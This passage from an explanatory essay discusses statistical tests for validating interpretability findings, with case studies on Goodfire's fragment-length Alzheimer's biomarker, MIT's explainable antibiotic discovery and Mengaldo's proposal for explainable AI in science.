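| Fit the network again with other random seeds | The pattern is an accident of one fit | All the networks use the mark |
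| Shuffle the labels | The analysis finds patterns in anything | 50% correct after shuffling, against 80% before |
| Fit a simple model to the proposed feature alone | The description of the network is wrong | 80% correct, as good as the network |
| Try the feature on an independent cohort | The pattern is peculiar to the original sample | 50% correct at a new hospital |
| Change the feature in an experiment | Something else causes both the feature and the outcome | Removing the mark cures nobody |

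The mark passes the first three tests. Retraining with new seeds can't rule it out, because even the optimal predictor would use it. Fitting the simple model only confirms that the analyst has correctly described what the network relies on.

To shuffle the labels, the analyst reassigns the diagnoses to the patients at random and repeats the whole analysis, including any search for features. If $k$ of $B$ shuffles give a result at least as good as the real one, the p-value is

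$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If the network does worse on all 999 shuffles than on the real labels, $p$ is 0.001. Shuffling across both hospitals breaks the link between the mark and illness, so the mark looks like a real sign of disease. Shuffling within each hospital is more revealing because it leaves 80% of hospital A's patients labelled ill. A network that uses only the mark is still right 80% of the time, even though the labels now have nothing to do with any individual patient.

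That version works only if somebody recorded which hospital each scan came from, but a negative control doesn't need that record. The analyst fits the same kind of network to an outcome that the inputs should not reveal, as Hill and his co-authors did when they used knee X-rays to predict whether patients drank beer. If the network can predict that outcome, the data contain clues that could also explain the result of interest.

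An independent cohort is a better test the more it differs from the original in the ways that could produce artefacts. A third hospital that received both difficult cases, like A, and easy ones, like B, would not help if it also used a different scanner for each group. Similarly, the COVID-19 networks could have gained accuracy from patients' sex in both of their datasets.

An experiment has to change the feature in the world, not just in the data. Editing the mark in a scan would change the network's prediction, but this shows only that the network uses the mark. McAnany and colleagues changed letters in the DNA of living yeast and measured the position of a real nucleosome. If an experiment like this succeeds, most of the other tests are unnecessary, since it hardly matters whether a second network would have suggested the same change.

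### The uncounted search

Suppose Laura tests 32 attributes of her pupils, none of which has anything to do with maths grades. At the 5% level, she should expect 1.6 significant results. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{32} \approx 81\%$$

If a researcher tests a set of attributes and then reports a regression with only the significant ones, its coefficients will look convincing, and readers will have no way of knowing about the others.

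The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Laura would need a p-value below 0.0016. With thousands of tests this becomes so strict that it misses most real effects, so many researchers control the share of false discoveries instead. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, they sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest $k$ for which

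$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

Researchers who run $m$ tests can choose the fraction $q$ of false results they will tolerate, then find the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $qk/m$. They then accept the $k$ results with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 tests and $q=0.1$, for example, they can accept ten results if the tenth smallest p-value is at most 0.001. On average, no more than about 10% of the accepted results will be false, at least if the tests are independent.

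Both methods require the number of tests, which may be unknown when the pattern comes from a network. An analyst might train autoencoders on several layers, scroll through thousands of features, stop at one whose examples look interesting, and try a few names for it before one fits. Each glance at a feature is an informal test, but no one records it. Regression with many variables has the same problem, though a table with 32 columns at least roughly limits the search.

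Testing on fresh data solves this problem without any need to count the patterns tried. If the analyst fixes one feature and one way of measuring it, then tests it once on cases that played no part in the choice, the ordinary 5% threshold is valid however long the search was. Ludwig and Mullainathan did this with the arrests they had set aside. But if the analyst sees a disappointing result, adjusts the feature and tests again on the same cases, those cases have become part of the search and are no longer fresh.

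### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

In January 2026, the AI company Goodfire described a search of this kind in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The search examined Pleiades, a medical foundation model built by Prima Mente, a company that studies brain diseases. Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token stands for either a DNA letter or a methyl group, a small chemical tag that cells attach to DNA. The pattern of these tags, called methylation, helps determine which genes a cell uses and differs between cell types.

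Dying cells release short fragments of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Enzymes cut DNA more easily where it isn't wrapped around a nucleosome, so a fragment's length is a clue to how the cell had packed it. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that the most common length in blood plasma is about 167 letters. About 147 of those were wrapped around the core of a nucleosome, and another protein held the remaining 20 or so. Fragments from tumours are generally shorter, and researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer.

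Prima Mente had blood samples from 81 people in a study at Oxford University, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. The patients and healthy controls were well matched for age and sex. A second network combined the representations of each person's fragments, first within each region of the genome and then across regions, and predicted whether the person had the disease.

Goodfire wanted to know what this prediction depended on. Probes showed that Pleiades's last layer encoded a fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its position in the genome less well. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work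 had led them to expect the features to track methylation.

They next fitted a logistic regression to fragment length alone. They calculated seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They repeated the feature selection on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 features chosen in at least 90 resamples. Finally, they tested the regression on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, which differed in age and method of diagnosis, and possibly in how the samples were collected and sequenced.

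### The scores

The results are AUROCs, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the same measure as for the cell models, here the chance that the classifier ranks a patient above a healthy person. If $s_i$ is the score of patient $i$ and $t_j$ that of healthy person $j$, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } s_i > t_j}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

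Guessing again scores 0.5 on average. Goodfire also put methylation through the same selection procedure, along with estimates of which types of cell the fragments came from:

| Inputs to the classifier | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
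| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |
| Final classifier, tested on Parkinson's disease | 0.51 | 0.41–0.62 |

The intervals are wide because 25 people make few pairs of one patient and one healthy person. If 13 of them were patients, there would be 13 × 12 = 156 pairs, and a score of 0.78 would mean the classifier ordered about 122 correctly. Moving one healthy person from the bottom of the ranking to the top would reverse 13 pairs and lower the score to about 0.70.

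Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for the 0.78. With these numbers, a classifier that guessed would do that well slightly less than 1% of the time. If all six classifiers tested on the OPTIMA cohort had been guessing, the chance that at least one would reach 0.78 would be no more than about 5%.

The new cohort matters because the search through 2,478 candidates could easily have produced a good score on the original 81 people by chance. If every candidate had been independent noise, the best one would typically have had an AUROC of about 0.73 on those people and 0.5 on anyone else. Resampling the same people only partly guards against this, because a chance difference among them reappears in most resamples. With a test at the 5% significance level on each resample, about three of 2,478 noise features would still pass in 90% of resamples.

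It is much less certain that fragment length is better than methylation. The two intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, but that doesn't settle the question, because both scores come from the same 25 people, and a sample that happens to be easy may raise both. The right method is to resample the people many times and calculate the difference between the scores each time. Goodfire doesn't report those differences. If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, the gap of 0.23 would have a standard error of about 0.16, so chance could explain it. The gap would be significant if the errors had a correlation of about 0.5 or more. The improvement from 0.78 to 0.84 is too small to interpret.

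Other research also gives reason not to dismiss methylation. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, cites work that used methylation to identify DNA from neurons in blood and correctly picked out every participant with Alzheimer's. Goodfire's procedure may have been a poor way to extract the signal from so few people.

### Biology or blood handling

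If the 0.78 holds up in a larger cohort, fragment length would be associated with Alzheimer's, but something other than the disease might explain the association. If a tube of blood stands for several hours before a technician separates the plasma, white blood cells break open and add long pieces of DNA, while enzymes keep cutting the existing fragments. Patients seen in a busy clinic and healthy volunteers invited to a research centre could easily differ in how long their tubes stood. An age difference or another illness could also affect the fragments.

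Goodfire tried to reduce such effects by replacing each person's values for each measure with their ranks across the 354 regions. If the median lengths in three regions are 150, 160 and 170 letters, the ranks are 1, 2 and 3. These ranks stay the same if poor handling adds ten letters everywhere, but the first two swap if it adds 15 letters in the first region and none in the second. White blood cells could have such an uneven effect, because some of the regions were chosen for their methylation in immune cells.

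The second cohort also gives some protection, because handling could explain the result only if it differed between patients and healthy people in a similar way in both studies. That is possible if both studies recruited patients through clinics and healthy volunteers by invitation.

Goodfire takes the score of 0.51 for Parkinson's as a sign that the classifier responds to Alzheimer's and not to brain disease in general. This result is more certain than the comparison with methylation, since its interval is narrower and excludes scores above 0.62. But it doesn't show whether the classifier learned to detect disease or differences in how the samples were handled. If the Parkinson's study handled all its samples alike, a classifier that had learned about handling would fail there too.

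Goodfire's researchers acknowledge that interpretability shows which features drive a model's predictions, not whether those features reflect the biology of the disease or artefacts of data collection. A cheap experiment could answer part of the question. A laboratory could divide fresh blood from each of a few dozen volunteers into two tubes, process one immediately and the other the next morning, and calculate the 11 features for both. If the features hardly differed between the two tubes, handling delays would be a poor explanation for the finding. If they differed as much as they do between patients and healthy people, there would be serious reason to doubt the finding.

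The write-up doesn't mention several of the weaker tests either, such as using new random seeds for the classifier, shuffling the diagnoses, or training an autoencoder on a copy of Pleiades with random weights. The last would be especially informative because a network can easily encode the length of an input, so even an untrained one might have length features. If it did, the autoencoder's discovery of these features would be less impressive, though the attribution to the diagnosis would still need explaining.

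Goodfire also plotted the representations along three principal components and found that fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve. This is weak evidence of anything biological, because principal components of smoothly changing data tend to be waves, as with the phantom oscillations in the nuclear network, and plotting a wave that crosses zero once against one that crosses it twice gives a U. The researchers give more weight to the curvature near 167 letters, but they describe it as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

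### What has happened since January

Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page about its work for its customer Prima Mente, says that the biomarkers are undergoing experimental validation and that a publication will follow. As of early December 2026, no validation results or independent replication seem to have appeared. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports that Prima Mente is running a clinical study of Pleiades that collects both blood and brain tissue over time at 15 British sites. Those samples could provide a much larger test.

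Two other publications provide indirect evidence about the finding. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 letters, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). This rules out a large general shortening of fragments, but it doesn't contradict Goodfire's finding, because lengths can change in particular regions without changing the overall median. The 2025 review cites an earlier comparison that found notable differences in fragmentation between patients and healthy people, which makes Goodfire's finding somewhat more credible but also somewhat less new.

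The finding has little immediate use in diagnosis because blood tests for Alzheimer's already exist. American regulators had cleared four by September 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). The first, cleared in May 2025, measures two proteins associated with the disease. Fragment length would matter more if it revealed something about how brain or immune cells die in Alzheimer's, but nobody has tested whether it does.

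Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* gives the AUROC of Pleiades as about 0.82 and describes the simple classifiers as approaching it. The Pleiades figure comes from Prima Mente's original preprint, so the classifiers may have been tested on a different group of people. If both were tested on the same people, the similar scores would be good evidence that Goodfire had correctly identified what the network uses.

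Goodfire's *Life Sciences* web page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That overstates a result that is based on 25 people and may be an artefact. The research post is more modest and presents interpretability as a tool for "hypothesis triage", or deciding what to test first. The study supports this, because the researchers would have guessed methylation, and studying the network led them to fragment length, which worked at least as well. Still, cancer researchers were already using fragment length, so a careful analyst might have tried it without looking inside the network.

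### Antibiotics from a network's explanations

Chemists are in a better position, because they can buy or make a molecule with the proposed feature and test what it does. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues at MIT did this while looking for drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*. Some strains, known as MRSA, resist many common antibiotics.

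Researchers first tested in the laboratory whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped bacteria from growing and whether it harmed human cells. They then fitted networks to these results. Each network takes a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds and returns the probability that it is active or toxic. The researchers used the networks to predict the activity and toxicity of about 12 million other compounds.

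To explain a high prediction, the researchers had a search program cut pieces off the molecule and rerun the network, looking for a small part that the network would still rate as active on its own. They call this part a rationale. Molecules with the same rationale form a possible structural class, a group of drugs built around a shared chemical core. The number of candidates shrank at each stage:

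| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Compounds tested to provide data for the networks | 39,312 |
| Compounds whose activity the networks predicted | 12,076,365 |
| Compounds then tested in the laboratory | 283 |
| Compounds from one class that worked in mice | 2 |

Active compounds were more common in the classes defined by rationales. This result tests the explanation. Finding only that compounds with high predictions tended to work would have shown that the network predicts well, but the rationales could still have been meaningless. Chemists can test the explanation further by changing the core of a molecule, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the activity disappears.

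According to MIT News, each of the two compounds reduced the number of MRSA bacteria about tenfold in mice with skin infections and in mice with deeper infections. Wong told MIT News there was strong evidence that this class of compounds works by breaking down the difference in charge and acidity that bacteria maintain across their cell membrane and use to produce energy. The compounds do little damage to human cells. Finding the mechanism took further laboratory work, because a rationale identifies part of a molecule but not what that part does to a bacterium.

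The study also had the advantage that its training data came from 39,312 small experiments, in which researchers added a compound to bacteria and observed the result. An association in these data between a chemical structure and dying bacteria is therefore already close to an effect of the compound. Goodfire could not run a similar experiment with Alzheimer's disease, so it had only associations in blood samples from people who also differed in many other ways.

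A wrong explanation would have done little harm here, because the researchers would have bought some useless compounds and learned within days that they were useless. But they still had to choose 283 compounds out of 12 million, and a good explanation improves that choice. It also helps chemists decide which part of the molecule to keep when they improve it.

No drug has come of it yet. In June 2025, Phare Bio, a non-profit that works with Collins's laboratory, announced that it was advancing candidates towards preclinical development, the stage before any trial in people. Phare Bio says the partnership has produced three new antibiotic classes. The American Society for Microbiology's *Harnessing AI to Revolutionize Antibiotic Discovery*, from August 2025, reports no new class in 40 years. The two statements use different standards, because a class that works in mice isn't yet one that doctors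 can prescribe. In December 2025, Phare Bio announced a partnership with the drug company Basilea that targets a different group of bacteria.

Later work has moved from choosing existing molecules to designing new ones, and many designs fail. In a question-and-answer document from GARDP (2026), an organisation that supports antibiotic development, one of the researchers lists 16 compounds based on a single chemical fragment, none of which had any activity. Another 16 that a model had designed from scratch were also inactive. Three other designs had no effect on ordinary *E. coli* but did affect mutants with a defective outer membrane, showing that the molecules could harm the bacteria but could not get into ordinary cells.

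### Explanation as part of the scientific method

Mengaldo (2024), in *Explainable AI and the Scientific Method*, proposes a general procedure for turning a network's explanations into knowledge. It starts with a network that predicts at least as well as the best existing theory. Scientists use interpretability methods to find which data were important to the network's predictions (the "machine view"), then compare this with what people in their field already believe (the "human view"). If the two views agree, the network becomes somewhat more credible. If they differ, scientists look for a hypothesis that would explain the difference, and test it.

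Mengaldo requires the machine view to be accurate, so that it reflects what the network uses; reproducible, at least statistically; and understandable, in terms that connect to what experts know. The paper sketches how this might work for heart recordings and extreme weather forecasts, but reports no results from either.

The Alzheimer's study follows this pattern closely. The human view favoured methylation, the machine view favoured fragment length, and the difference led to a hypothesis. But an artefact can also produce such a difference. The network that relied on markers in the corners of X-rays was also using something radiologists don't. A surprising result is therefore worth testing before anyone believes it.

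The three requirements don't help with this, since the scanner's mark could meet all of them. An accurate method would find it every time, and any doctor would understand it. Mengaldo assumes that the network has learned causal relations, which is what needs to be established. He later warns that the patterns it finds may be spurious and may lead scientists to pursue wrong answers.

Mengaldo leaves the question of why the network used certain data to human experts, possibly assisted by language models. Language models would make hypotheses much quicker to produce, since one can suggest fifty plausible reasons for a feature in a minute. But researchers would also try more hypotheses and find it harder to keep count of them, and a researcher who tests all fifty on the same patients will probably find one that fits.
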